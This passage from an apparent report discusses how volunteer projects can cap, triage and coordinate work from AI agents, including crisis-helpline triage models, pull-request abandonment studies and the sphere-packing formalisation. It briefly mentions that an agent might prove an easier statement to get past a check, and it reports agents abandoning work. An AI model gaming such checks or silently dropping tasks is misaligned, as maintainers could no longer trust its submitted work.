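A cap on submissions works better per operator than per account, because an operator can easily avoid an account cap by opening another account. A project can require every agent to name its operator and let all of that operator's agents share one allowance. Some operators will lie or stay anonymous, so the project could treat all agents without a known operator as if they had the same one. Ten anonymous agents would then compete for one or two places in the queue.

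A small project is better off limiting how many submissions an operator can have open at once than how many they can send per day. If the reviewers are away for a week, a daily limit of five lets an operator send 35 submissions, while a limit of two open submissions lets in only two. An abandoned pull request should count toward its operator's limit until someone closes it.

| Operator's last ten decided submissions | Open at once |
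|---|---:|
| Fewer than ten decided so far | 1 |
| 0–4 accepted | 1 |
| 5–7 accepted | 2 |
| 8–10 accepted | 4 |

Ten decisions are a small sample. An operator whose work deserves acceptance half the time would get eight or more of the ten accepted about one time in 18, so the top limit should be low enough not to cause trouble if someone reaches it by luck. Operators may also build a record with trivial changes, much as AI writers choose easy posts. Accepted typo corrections should therefore raise an operator's limit only for typo corrections, not for changes to login code.

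Third, a project can close its queue to agents when reviewers have no time left. Suppose five reviewers each give three hours a week, and a review takes 30 minutes. They can do 30 reviews a week. If people send 20 pull requests a week, the reviewers have time for ten from agents. The project could stop accepting agents' pull requests when ten are waiting and start again when the number falls to five, so that the queue doesn't open and close every few hours. The queue should stay open to people throughout, so that agents don't shut out the newcomers the project hopes to keep.

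When reviewers are busy with a release or away on holiday, the maintainers should lower the limit of ten to match the reviewing time available. Operators will complain less if the project publishes the rule and the current limit, because they can then see that it has not singled them out.

Closing a queue is safe only when the work can wait. The flood-relief network can limit how many routine proposals its own agents make, but it can't turn away a request for help just because volunteers are busy. If a resident's agent enters 600 requests overnight, a coordinator can phone the resident and ask them to stop the copying. The network still has to accept all 600 and find the urgent ones quickly, since one may come from a woman running out of oxygen.

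## Sorting incoming cases by urgency and by who should handle them

A project that can't turn cases away has to decide which to handle first, which emergency services call triage. In the flood-relief network, the sorting agent does this for 2,000 requests a day. If it makes a mistake, someone whose oxygen is running out may wait behind people who need blankets.

### Two decisions that projects often merge

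Triage involves deciding how soon someone must deal with a case and whether that should be an agent or a person. A single priority score, with high-scoring cases going to people and the rest to software, is not enough for both decisions because the urgent cases and the cases that need a person are not always the same.

| | An agent can handle it | A person should handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A family leaving home asks which shelter is open | A man is on a roof in rising water |
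| Can wait | Someone asks whether the network received a request for blankets | A woman asks the network to keep her new address from her husband |

If each request got a single score, the woman's would probably rank low and go to an agent, which might include her address in a routine message. The question about shelters would rank high and wait for a volunteer, although an agent could answer it in seconds from a list that coordinators keep up to date. The sorting agent should therefore record how urgent each request is separately from who should handle it, and quickly pass the request to a person if it can't determine either one.

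Some projects need only one of the two decisions. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, uses a model to order texters by urgency, but a volunteer talks to every one of them. In Galaxy Zoo, no galaxy is urgent, so the only question is whether a person needs to look at it. *When AI Listens First* (2026), a mathematical study of helplines, examines a design that combines the two decisions, in which an AI system sorts callers and also offers them emotional support. The study is a queueing model, so it is not evidence of how real callers would fare.

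### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the sorting agent scores each request from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it is life-threatening. The network picks a threshold, and every request that scores at or above it goes straight to a person. The agent makes a false positive error if it flags a flooded cellar as life-threatening, and a false negative error if it leaves a failing oxygen supply in the ordinary pile. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

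| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Urgent requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Other requests wrongly flagged, out of 1,900 | 190 (10%) | 570 (30%) |
| Requests sent to people | 285 | 669 |
| Share of those that are urgent | 33% | 15% |
| Volunteer-hours at 10 minutes each | 47.5 | 111.5 |

The looser threshold takes 64 more hours a day and finds four more people in danger, or one for every 16 hours. Spread across 300 volunteers, the 64 hours come to about 13 minutes each. Most volunteers would surely give that much time to help four people in danger, but the choice is harder if the hours come from boat crews. The looser threshold helps only if enough people are on shift to read what it flags. Otherwise, an urgent request may wait behind hundreds of false alarms.

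The network could use both thresholds. The 285 highest-scoring requests would get a full assessment immediately, and the next 384 would each get a one-minute check from a volunteer who only decides whether the request seems urgent. These checks would take 6.4 hours in total. Even if volunteers caught only three of the four extra urgent requests, the network would miss two a day instead of five. The work would take about 54 hours, plus the time to assess the requests the volunteers picked out.

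The harm from missing an urgent request depends on what happens to the remaining requests. If volunteers read them later, the person who needed urgent help waits too long. If an agent answers and closes them, nobody may ever discover the mistake. The sorting agent should therefore be able to move a request down the queue but not close it. Even so, the 1,715 requests below the stricter threshold would take 286 hours to assess in full, so many would wait until the next day.

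### Finding misses by checking at random

Volunteers who read only flagged requests will see 190 false alarms a day and none of the five misses. They may well conclude that the agent is too cautious and ask for a stricter threshold, which would cause more misses. A few of the people whose requests were missed will call again to ask where their boat is, but those in the most danger may be the least able to call.

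The network can find urgent requests that were ranked too low by having volunteers check a random sample of the low-ranked ones. Suppose they check 100 of the 1,715 each day, or about one in 17. Over two weeks, they would expect to find about four urgent requests. Multiplying by 17 gives an estimate of nearly 70 misses in that time, or five a day. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be from one to twelve a day. But if a change to the agent caused it to miss 20 a day, the volunteers would find about eight in the first week, which should be enough to show that something is wrong.

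At two minutes a request, these checks take a little over three hours a day. Volunteers should do them on the day the requests arrive, so that they can still help anyone whose request the agent ranked too low. They should not know which requests the agent ranked low, because they might then expect to find nothing urgent. The easiest way to hide this is to mix the sample in with flagged requests.

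Checking only the requests just below the threshold would never reveal the urgent ones that the agent confidently ranked near the bottom, and the result would be a poor guide to the total number of misses. But more of the misses are probably just below the threshold, so a project with enough time can do both kinds of check, as long as it counts them separately.

Random checks measure how often an agent fails, but they catch few of the individual failures. STAT's *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023) reports that supervisors at Protocall, a company that answers crisis calls, reviewed less than 3% of their human staff's calls, mostly chosen at random, and found it difficult to catch problems that way. Protocall was therefore testing software that analyses recordings of calls. Mental Health Innovations' *AI at scale* says that the British text line Shout already uses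 a model to flag volunteers whose conversations regularly feel scripted, and that coaches then read those conversations and decide whether the volunteer needs help. The flood-relief network could use a second model in the same way to look for missed requests, but it would still need the random checks, because the second model might make the same errors as the first.

### What Crisis Text Line's model ranks

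In a press release, Crisis Text Line (2026) reported over 12 million conversations in the United States since 2013 and 125,000 trained volunteers. Its first triage system moved a conversation to the top of the queue if the person's opening messages contained any word from a list of 50, including "die" and "suicide". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* gives two examples of the list's mistakes. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

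The charity then trained a model on the opening messages of conversations that volunteers had later rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, by December 2017 a newer model identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk of suicide, and the charity could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

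However, it didn't publish a false positive rate with the 86% figure, and a model that flagged everyone would catch 100%. The false positive rate matters more when imminent risk is rare. Pisani, Gould and colleagues (2022), in *Individuals who text crisis text line*, analysed 85,877 people who used the service between October 2017 and October 2018. Volunteers recorded suicidal thoughts for 23% of them. For 1.4%, they recorded suicidal thoughts together with a plan, access to the means and an intention to act within 24 hours, which is how the charity defines imminent risk.

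At that rate, 10,000 texters would include 140 at imminent risk. A model that caught 86% of them would find about 120 and miss 20. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,860, it would raise 493 false alarms, and only about one flag in five would be right. The 5% is invented, but as in the vandalism example, most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Overall accuracy is even less useful. Crisis Text Line reported 90.2% for its earlier model, but at this rate a model that flagged nobody would be 98.6% accurate. The true share at imminent risk may be somewhat higher than 1.4%, because the analysis covered only people who answered a survey, and the charity didn't send the survey after conversations in which it had called emergency services.

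False alarms do less harm here than in many other systems. Every texter gets a volunteer, so a false alarm moves one person ahead of others, who may wait a little longer. Someone the model misses waits in the ordinary part of the queue, and the volunteer who eventually answers can still recognise the danger.

### What its volunteers decide

The model affects when a person gets help but not who gives it. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of conversations from 2015 to 2020, reports that the service assigned texters to volunteers at random. The volunteer, who has about 30 hours of training, finds out whether the person is thinking of suicide and whether they have a plan, the means and a time in mind. The volunteer then tries to calm the situation and agree with the person on a way to stay safe. If the person won't or can't do that, the service contacts emergency services, which happens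 in less than 1% of conversations. Nancy Lublin, then the charity's chief executive, told Tri States Public Radio (2020) that paid supervisors with relevant master's degrees watch the conversations live.

Outside researchers have studied these conversations more than the ranking. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022) found in *Crisis text-line interventions* that nearly 90% of suicidal texters who answered the survey called the conversation helpful, and nearly half said they felt less suicidal afterwards. But only 22.5% of all texters answered, and the study had no comparison group. The charity helped fund both of these 2022 papers, and one of its employees was a co-author. Neither paper tested whether the model ranked the right people first.

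The 86% figure is the charity's own, and no one seems to have checked it independently. It also measures how well the model agrees with volunteers' ratings, which aren't always right.

### Other tests of crisis triage

A study of another text service suggests how unreliable such ratings can be. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, where the counsellors are licensed or eligible for a licence. The study's main model read whole conversations, not just the opening messages. It missed 38% of the conversations that counsellors had rated as higher risk and wrongly flagged 7% of the others.

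Four people then reread the model's supposed errors. They judged that 47% of 32 supposed misses were lower risk, as the model had rated them, and found signs of suicidal thinking in about 61% of the 33 supposed false alarms. So the model was probably better than its miss rate suggests. But the reviewers reread only cases where the model's rating differed from the counsellor's, so they could not have found dangerous cases that both had rated lower risk.

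The same study shows how much a threshold can matter. It compared its main model with a simpler one that relied on word frequencies. Given a random pair of conversations, one higher-risk and one lower-risk, the main model would score the higher-risk one higher about 90% of the time, and the simpler model about 88%. Although the simpler model ranked conversations nearly as well, it missed 60% of the higher-risk ones. It also wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, so its threshold was probably stricter. A project should compare agents at several thresholds, because the one that looks worse may only need a different setting.

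The best results come from a paid service. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a system that looks for crisis messages from patients of a national telehealth provider, first with keywords and then with a simple statistical model. Among the 102,471 messages it processed in October 2022, it caught 98% of the crises, and 66% of the messages it flagged were crises. The typical wait for a crisis specialist to assess a message fell from 9 hours to between 8 and 13 minutes.

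This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) notes that the provider's own head of data science helped lead the work. But a fall in response time from 9 hours to 13 minutes is hard to attribute to these limitations alone. The fall depended on specialists being available to read the flagged messages, so a volunteer project with nobody free at 3 a.m. would get the same flags without the faster response.

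### Dividing images between models and volunteers

Citizen science projects have no urgent cases, but they have far more images than volunteers can classify, so they want people to review only the images where their input helps. A common method is to let the model classify an image when it is very confident and send the rest to volunteers.

In *Identifying animal species in camera trap images using deep learning and citizen science*, Willi, Pitman and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs from four wildlife projects. The models correctly classified images as empty or not 91.2% to 98.0% of the time, and identified the species correctly 88.7% to 92.7% of the time. When the researchers discarded low-confidence predictions, the remaining ones were as accurate as volunteers' classifications. In a live experiment on Zooniverse, combining a model with volunteers reduced human effort by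 43% while keeping overall accuracy the same.

Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, replayed old votes from Galaxy Zoo to see how much faster the project could have gone. They first gave more weight to reliable volunteers and stopped collecting votes once an answer was clear. This method classified 226,124 galaxies in 92 days of project time and agreed with the original results 95.7% of the time. When they added a model that learned from the volunteers as they worked, the system classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times the original rate, but agreement fell to 93.1%. Much of the gain over the original project came from using volunteers' votes more efficiently rather than from replacing them.

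Zooniverse projects now routinely combine models with volunteers, but the work left for volunteers may be harder and less enjoyable, as with the removal of blank images.

High average accuracy can also hide the loss of something rare. Suppose a model confidently classifies 60,000 photographs and is right 99% of the time. The 600 mistakes may not matter if they are scattered among common animals. But if the set includes 400 photographs of a rare cat and the model labels most of them as leopards, the cat could almost disappear from the results. The researchers would not learn this from the volunteers, who never see the photographs the model is confident about. The researchers need to check a random sample of the confident decisions, as the relief network does.

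### Damage maps that are half right

After a disaster, coordinators may accept much less accurate information if it comes quickly. Thomas Manzini, a doctoral researcher at Texas A&M University, works on CLARKE, an AI system that marks damage to buildings and roads in drone images. Responders used it during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that Manzini ran tabletop exercises in which emergency managers in Florida talked through their response to an imaginary disaster. The managers would work with damage information that was 50% accurate if they could have it within a day.

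This finding comes from an interview with Manzini that doesn't give the number of participants or define accuracy. If the system sorts houses into several levels of damage, being right half the time is much better than guessing, and many of the errors may be off by only one level. But 50% may be no better than a coin toss if the system only classifies houses as damaged or undamaged. People may also accept errors more readily in an exercise than when their own crews are on the road.

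Even so, the preference makes sense for some decisions. Suppose a map covers 400 houses and half of the labels are wrong. If most errors are small and aren't biased toward one area, a coordinator can still see that the riverside is worse than the hill, and send survey teams and supplies there first. The teams will soon correct the map, and a wrong first guess may waste only an afternoon.

That tolerance for error doesn't extend to decisions that depend on a single label. Errors that average out over a district can still mislead a crew checking whether a particular bridge is safe. The network should not use such a map to decide that a house is empty, skip a street in a search for survivors or refuse a family aid because their home looks intact from above. A turnaround of "within a day" is also far too slow for the 100 life-threatening requests.

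Evidence from real disasters is limited. Shams's *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* reviewed 27 articles and reports and found that most of the studies were conceptual or relied on simulations and experiments. Few looked at how systems perform when communications fail. The relief network should therefore treat its first flood with a damage-mapping agent as a trial and have crews record whether the map was right about each place they visit.

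### Who triage misses

An agent can have a good overall miss rate and still fail one group badly. Suppose that over ten days the relief network receives 900 life-threatening requests in the area's main language and 100 in another. The sorting agent catches 98% of the first group and 68% of the second, so it misses 18 requests in the main language and 32 in the other. Its overall miss rate is 5% (50 of 1,000), but it is 16 times as likely to miss a request in the second language.

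The size of that gap is invented, but crisis services do know much less about some languages than others. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first system to classify suicide risk in helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. They note that the published analysis of another helpline, Sahar, which answers in both Hebrew and Arabic, used only the Hebrew chats. A relief network can translate requests before sorting them, but a translation may lose the phrase that made a request urgent. It is safer to have speakers of each language check a random sample of the low-ranked requests in that language. A sample drawn from all 2,000 requests would contain too few in the less common languages to reveal a problem.

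Age can also matter. Pisani and colleagues found that 76% of Crisis Text Line's texters were under 25, and only 152 of the 81,056 who gave their age were 65 or older. A model trained on these messages has very few examples of how older people describe danger. The charity says in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that its triage helps people in all demographic groups get equally good service. Others could check that if the charity published the model's miss rate for each group.

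Relying on social media adds another bias. If the sorting agent treats many posts about a street as a sign of urgency, it will favour people with large families, popular accounts or good photographs. An 80-year-old who lives alone and doesn't use social media may have nobody to post for her. The number of posts may help the network confirm that a street is flooded, but it should not raise one household's request above another's.

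No sorting method can find people whose requests never arrive. Floods cut power and destroy phone masts, so the worst-hit streets may send the fewest messages. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,179 AI products for emergency work and reports that most stop working without an internet connection. Services for survivors were among the areas with the fewest products. Satellite links help, but during Hurricane Ian, Manzini's team quickly used up the capacity of theirs with drone images.

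Manzini says his team's checks after Hurricanes Helene and Debby found more problems with cameras and image quality than with differences between rich and poor areas. This is encouraging for damage maps, which don't depend on residents asking for help. He still recommends combining the maps with local knowledge to find the most vulnerable people.

The flood-relief network can look for flooded streets that have sent unusually few requests. Each morning, a coordinator could compare the number of requests from each street with a map of the floodwater. If a street of 80 houses is under a metre of water and has sent two requests, while similar streets have sent 20 each, a crew should knock on doors there. The network also needs a way to accept requests on paper or by radio, and volunteers should enter them in the same queue, so that people without phones don't automatically end up last.

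## Dividing work without duplicating or dropping it

After a project has sorted its cases, someone has to take each one. Two crews may set off for the same house, or a case may be dropped because everyone assumes someone else is handling it. A project can prevent many of these mistakes by keeping a public record of who is doing what, provided that entries expire when the person or agent named in them stops responding.

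### The arithmetic of duplication

Suppose a software project has 200 open tasks, and 50 volunteers each pick one at random without telling the others. The chance that nobody picks a particular task is (199/200)^50, or about 78%. The volunteers therefore cover about 22% of the tasks, or 44, and about 6 of them waste their effort duplicating someone else's work.

The waste grows as the queue shrinks. If the same 50 volunteers each picked at random from only 50 tasks, they would cover about 32 tasks, and the other 18 picks would be duplicates. In practice, many volunteers will want the same interesting task, although differences in skill and taste also spread them out.

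Copies of one agent may all choose the same task, for the same reason that they make the same errors. If ten copies with the same instructions all pick the top-ranked task, nine of them waste their effort and the other 199 tasks are left untouched. Operators who can't coordinate with one another could easily improve on this by having each copy pick at random from the 20 highest-ranked tasks. Ten copies would then cover about eight tasks.

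Reviewers also lose time. If each review takes 30 minutes, they spend five hours reviewing ten pull requests for the same bug.

### Claims and leases step by step

A claim is a public record that a named person or agent has taken on a task. A lease is a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. A project can run leases as follows:

1. A volunteer or agent takes the task in one indivisible operation. The software checks that the task is free and records the claim, and no other claim can get in between.
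2. The software records the holder, the operator if the holder is an agent, and the time when the lease expires.
3. The holder renews the lease while working.
4. A holder who can't finish releases the task at once, with a note of what they tried.
5. If the holder neither renews nor releases the lease, it expires and the task returns to the queue. It keeps its original urgency and arrival time, so that it doesn't go to the back.
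6. The project marks the task complete only after a person or a reliable automatic check confirms the result.

The first step matters more for agents than for people. Two volunteers sharing a spreadsheet will seldom choose the same row in the same second. But two agents may both see that a task is free and write their names beside it a moment later, each treating the task as its own.

*Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for formalising mathematics, which means translating a proof into code that a program can check line by line. An organiser's agent publishes tasks on GitHub, and contributors' agents claim them by commenting. If several agents claim the same task, it goes to the one whose comment comes first in GitHub's ordering. An agent renews its claim by editing its comment, and can hand the task back with a single command. If a claim goes a day without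 an update, the task becomes available again.

Choir also requires two checks before a task counts as complete. Software checks that the submitted proof compiles, adds no new assumptions and leaves the published statement unchanged, since an agent could otherwise prove something easier. The organiser's agent then reviews the work before accepting it. If an agent finds a task too large, it can submit a plan for splitting it, and the organiser can publish the smaller tasks. When a submission narrowly fails, the next agent can start from the partial result.

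Qi and Weber have tested Choir mainly on textbook material, with only a few agents, so it is unclear how well it would work with hundreds.

A holder may still return after their lease has expired. For example, an agent might lose its connection, then reconnect and submit its result after another has taken over the task. To handle this, the project can number every lease and accept results only under the latest one. When the late holder is a volunteer, it's kinder to look at their work before rejecting it, because it may be better than what the new holder has done so far.

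### How long a lease should last

A long lease leaves abandoned tasks waiting, while a short one takes tasks away from people who are still working on them.

An agent can easily renew a lease every five minutes, so a 15-minute lease is often long enough. The agent can miss two renewals without losing the task, and if it crashes, the task is free again within 15 minutes. A volunteer who works two evenings a week can't renew that often. For a small software change, a one-week lease would suit most people, with a reminder after five days and a button to renew. Choir's one-day limit falls in between and lets a contributor close their laptop overnight.

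Many open-source projects already have something like a long lease. A program called Stale Bot labels a pull request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it after another seven. Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, note that developers disagree about whether the bot helps, and some call it harmful.

Suppose volunteers claim 100 tasks and abandon 20. If each abandoned task stays blocked for 67 days, that adds up to 1,340 blocked days. A 14-day lease would cut the total to 280. But if five of the other 80 volunteers went on holiday and forgot to renew, someone else might start on their tasks. For most projects, the shorter lease would still be better.

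A renewal shows only that the agent's software is running. An agent stuck in a loop could renew its lease all week without making progress. The project can limit the lease's total time to, say, four hours, after which the agent must show partial work to continue. It should also limit how many tasks one operator may hold at once, for much the same reason that it caps submissions.

In the flood-relief network, the right lease length depends on how long the person in need can wait. A crew leader might get five minutes to accept a life-threatening request and an hour to accept a delivery of blankets. After the crew accepts, the lease should run until shortly after its expected arrival. If the lease expires, a coordinator should radio the crew before reassigning the request, because the crew may be in the middle of a rescue and have forgotten to update its status. If nobody answers, sending a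 second boat is sensible even if it duplicates work, because someone may die if no boat comes.

### A request that nobody took

The flood-relief network could lose an urgent request even if every agent does what its operator intended. In this example, the messaging agent texts crews after a coordinator accepts a proposed assignment.

| Time | What happens | Status in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | A woman reports that her oxygen will run out at about 18:00 | New |
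| 14:05 | The sorting agent marks the request as life-threatening, and the matching agent proposes a crew | Ready |
| 14:08 | A coordinator accepts the proposal. The messaging agent texts the crew leader and changes the status | Assigned |
| 14:09 | The text goes to a phone with a flat battery | Assigned |
| 14:40 | Another crew finishes a job nearby and looks through the unassigned requests | Assigned |
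| 15:30 | The woman calls again. A volunteer looks at the record and tells her that a crew is coming | Assigned |
| 17:00 | The evening coordinators take over and start with the unassigned requests | Assigned |
| 18:00 | The oxygen runs out, and no crew is on its way | Assigned |

Everyone who passed over the request reasonably took "assigned" to mean that a crew had the job, when it meant only that software had sent a text. The woman's second call should have saved her, but the volunteer who answered it relied on the same record.

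With a lease, the messaging agent would have marked the request "offered". Only the crew leader could have changed that to "accepted", and the offer would have expired after five minutes. At 14:13 the request would have returned to the top of the queue, nearly four hours before the oxygen ran out. The crew that became free at 14:40 would have seen it even if nobody else had.

The network should also have separate statuses for a crew that is on its way and a crew that has arrived. It should close the request only when the crew or the woman confirms that she has oxygen. This adds a few taps for the crew. For the 1,900 requests that are not life-threatening, "offered", "accepted" and "closed" are probably enough.

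If each request needs one message and even 2% of messages go unread, the network would drop 40 of its 2,000 requests a day, including two of the life-threatening ones.

### How often agents abandon pull requests

Most of the evidence on agents dropping work comes from software projects. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents, using a dataset other researchers collected in 2025. They called a pull request "ghosted" if it received feedback from a person, then had no new changes for more than 14 days, and was ultimately rejected. The ghosting rate ranged from 0.9% for Devin to 10.0% for OpenAI's Codex.

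*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Those written with the agent dated from February to April 2025. Projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of the others. The researchers then examined why projects had rejected 92 of the agent's pull requests.

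Rahman and colleagues studied pull requests that Stale Bot had marked as stale in 19 popular projects. The study gives a rough idea of how often contributions stall in general, but it does not separate agents' contributions from people's.

| Study | What counted as abandoned or stalled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | An agent's rejected pull request, with human feedback and no new changes for over 14 days | 3.8% of 2,364 rejected pull requests with feedback |
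| Watanabe and colleagues | An agent's pull request that closed because of inactivity | 2 of 92 rejected pull requests (2.2%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any contributor's pull request that Stale Bot marked as inactive | 14,234 of 1,210,878 pull requests (1.2%) |

The 3.8% figure for agents is a share of rejected pull requests with feedback, while the 1.2% figure for people is a share of all pull requests, so the two don't show that agents abandon work three times as often as people. The roughly 90 pull requests that Dao and colleagues counted are only 0.3% of all 33,707, but their definition of abandonment is also much narrower. It excludes pull requests that are still open but inactive, and those on which no person commented. A direct comparison would have to follow agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, with one definition and one time limit.

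Dao and colleagues write that agents "frequently fail" when a change needs several rounds of revision. Their rate of 3.8% is weak support for that, and they had no human comparison group. Some of the 90 may not be failures to respond, since a maintainer who wrote "we don't want this feature" would have left nothing to revise. But Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejections, so more work may have been abandoned than they could identify. They also studied developers who had contributed to the same projects without the agent, so their results may not apply to agents run by people new to a project.

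These rates partly reflect operators' behavior, because many agents won't return to a pull request unless someone runs them again, and an operator may have lost interest. A project can therefore hold the operator to the terms of the lease, whichever agent does the work.

Reviewers cause stalls too. Rahman and colleagues linked stalls mainly to poor communication, including late feedback and unclear next steps, and also to technical problems such as failing tests. In their study, 39.56% of contributors submitted another pull request. The study can't show how many would have done so if their work hadn't stalled, but a project may lose volunteers whose work stalls.

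### How many agent pull requests are duplicates

The best measure of duplication comes from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), which examined a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from five agents to find out why each had failed. In 142 cases, nearly a quarter, a maintainer pointed to another pull request that already made the same change. Excluding the 228 that closed without meaningful human involvement and the 38 that were no longer available, duplicates made up 43% of the remaining 334.

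Watanabe and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. The most common reason people gave for rejecting the agent's work, in 11 of the 33 cases with a comment, was that the project had chosen another solution.

Projects merged about 71% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the dataset that Ehsani and colleagues used. If a quarter of the rest were duplicates, duplicates would make up about 7% of the total. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled the five agents evenly, although Codex had written most of the pull requests. They also had no human comparison group, and some duplicates may be deliberate. In one of their examples, a maintainer closed a pull request because a later one combined several changes.

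Agents have many chances to overlap in their work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. Most of these could be separate tasks, but each agent would have to check for overlap. This analysis covers the same 33,596 pull requests, so it doesn't independently confirm the amount of duplication.

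Duplicates also make rejection rates a poor measure of agents' skill, because a project has no use for a second fix for the same bug, even if it is correct. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

Projects can reduce duplicate work by requiring agreement before the work starts. Treude and Baltes report that Rust, an open-source programming language, accepts changes from language models only if contributors have arranged them in advance, among other conditions. In effect, the contributor has to claim the task. This would prevent most duplicates, but every change would require a short conversation.

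But a claim prevents duplicate work only on the task it names. If two people report the same bug, two agents can each claim one report and write the same fix. The flood-relief network has the same problem when several people report the same family, so it should merge duplicate requests before offering them to crews.

### How the Equational Theories Project shared out its work

Mathematicians have had some success dividing large projects among people and automated tools. The Equational Theories Project studied 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as "*x* combined with *y* equals *y* combined with *x*". For each pair of laws, its contributors wanted to know whether anything that obeys the first must also obey the second. They wanted to answer all of these roughly 22 million questions with proofs in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

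The mathematician Terence Tao assigned tasks by hand in an earlier project he organised. He posted lists of tasks in a chat forum, contributors asked for the ones they wanted, and he wrote their names beside those tasks. Contributors could hand tasks back and didn't have to worry about others competing for the same task, but keeping the lists up to date took a lot of Tao's time.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that the new project, which had more than 50 collaborators, automated much of this. Organisers published tasks on a public board, and contributors claimed them by commenting. A script limited each task to one claimant at a time. The contributor then submitted a pull request, software checked the proof, and people reviewed it. The board showed a task as complete only after the project accepted the pull request. Contributors could give up a task at any point, and organisers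 could step in to fix errors.

Automated tools could settle huge numbers of the 22 million questions together, so nobody had to claim each one as a separate task. A small multiplication table that satisfies one law but not another proves that the first doesn't imply the second. A computer search through about 4.3 billion small tables found 524 that together settled 61.9% of all the questions, using 165 hours of processor time. People looked for ideas that would let other automated provers settle more groups of questions, and worked on difficult cases individually.

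The method depends on being able to check work easily and reliably. If Lean accepts a proof, it hardly matters whether a person or a program wrote it. But Lean doesn't check whether someone has stated the wrong theorem, so organisers still had to review definitions and statements. They found that having few maintainers at the start had weakened this review. The claim board also didn't prevent every duplication, because it can't help with work that someone finished elsewhere years ago. Contributors developed one piece of theory before they realised that Lean's main shared library already had it, and by then they thought it wasn't worth changing their code.

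Other projects have since adopted the system, including one to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. A relief network could also use the board and allow only one claimant per task, but it has no equivalent of Lean to check the work, so a person has to confirm that the boat arrived.

### The sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing problem is to arrange equal balls so that they fill as much space as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalise the proof in Lean. They opened the project to the public in June 2025 and divided it into small tasks that people could reserve.

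*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) confirms reports that an AI system then finished the work. Gauss, built by the start-up Math, Inc., completed the eight-dimensional proof in five days. Project members wrote the paper with Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc., so the two sides agree on the basic facts. *AI just verified a proof*, an opinion piece in Live Science, says that contributors had expected the remaining work to take months. Gauss later formalised the 24-dimensional proof too.

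The five days cover only the last part of the work. Gauss started from a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean that people had written over nearly two years. It brought the total to 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up cut to 60,000. A contributor's slides, *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026), give 200,000 lines for the eight-dimensional proof alone, but that is probably the total for both proofs, since Poiroux put the 24-dimensional one at around 120,000.

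The contributors had not objected to AI as such. One of them developed tools for Claude and then submitted 36 pull requests, 16 of which the project had accepted by the time its maintainers wrote the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. In autumn 2025, Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the proof. The company submitted some of the results and then stopped writing, so the team assumed it had lost interest. In December, Hariharan and Viazovska publicly invited AI companies to take part. On 30 January 2026, Math, Inc.'s chief executive met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished.

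So for more than two months, volunteers couldn't know which tasks were still worth doing. Hariharan told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*) that his team had spent two years on the project and had planned to base a student's thesis on part of it. Poiroux replied that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time. He admitted that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences".

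Contributors also complained about the result. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem; the contributors wanted to understand it better and build code that others could reuse. Gauss wrote repetitive code, made some proofs hundreds of lines long and proved the trivial fact that 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a fear that nobody would have a reason to clean up the code if Math, Inc. took the credit. Avigad adds that the company has since shared credit and promised to help revise the code. He is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so he is not neutral, but that connection makes his cautious optimism more persuasive.

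Leases would have prevented some of this. If Math, Inc. had claimed the tasks it was attempting, volunteers could have worked on others, and any task it claimed would have returned to the board after a few weeks without an update. But the plan was public, and a lease can't stop a company from finishing the work privately. Refusing to use the result would have meant throwing away a correct proof. A better option is to ask companies at first contact which parts they want to attempt and when they will report back. The project can also mark the tasks it is keeping for students.

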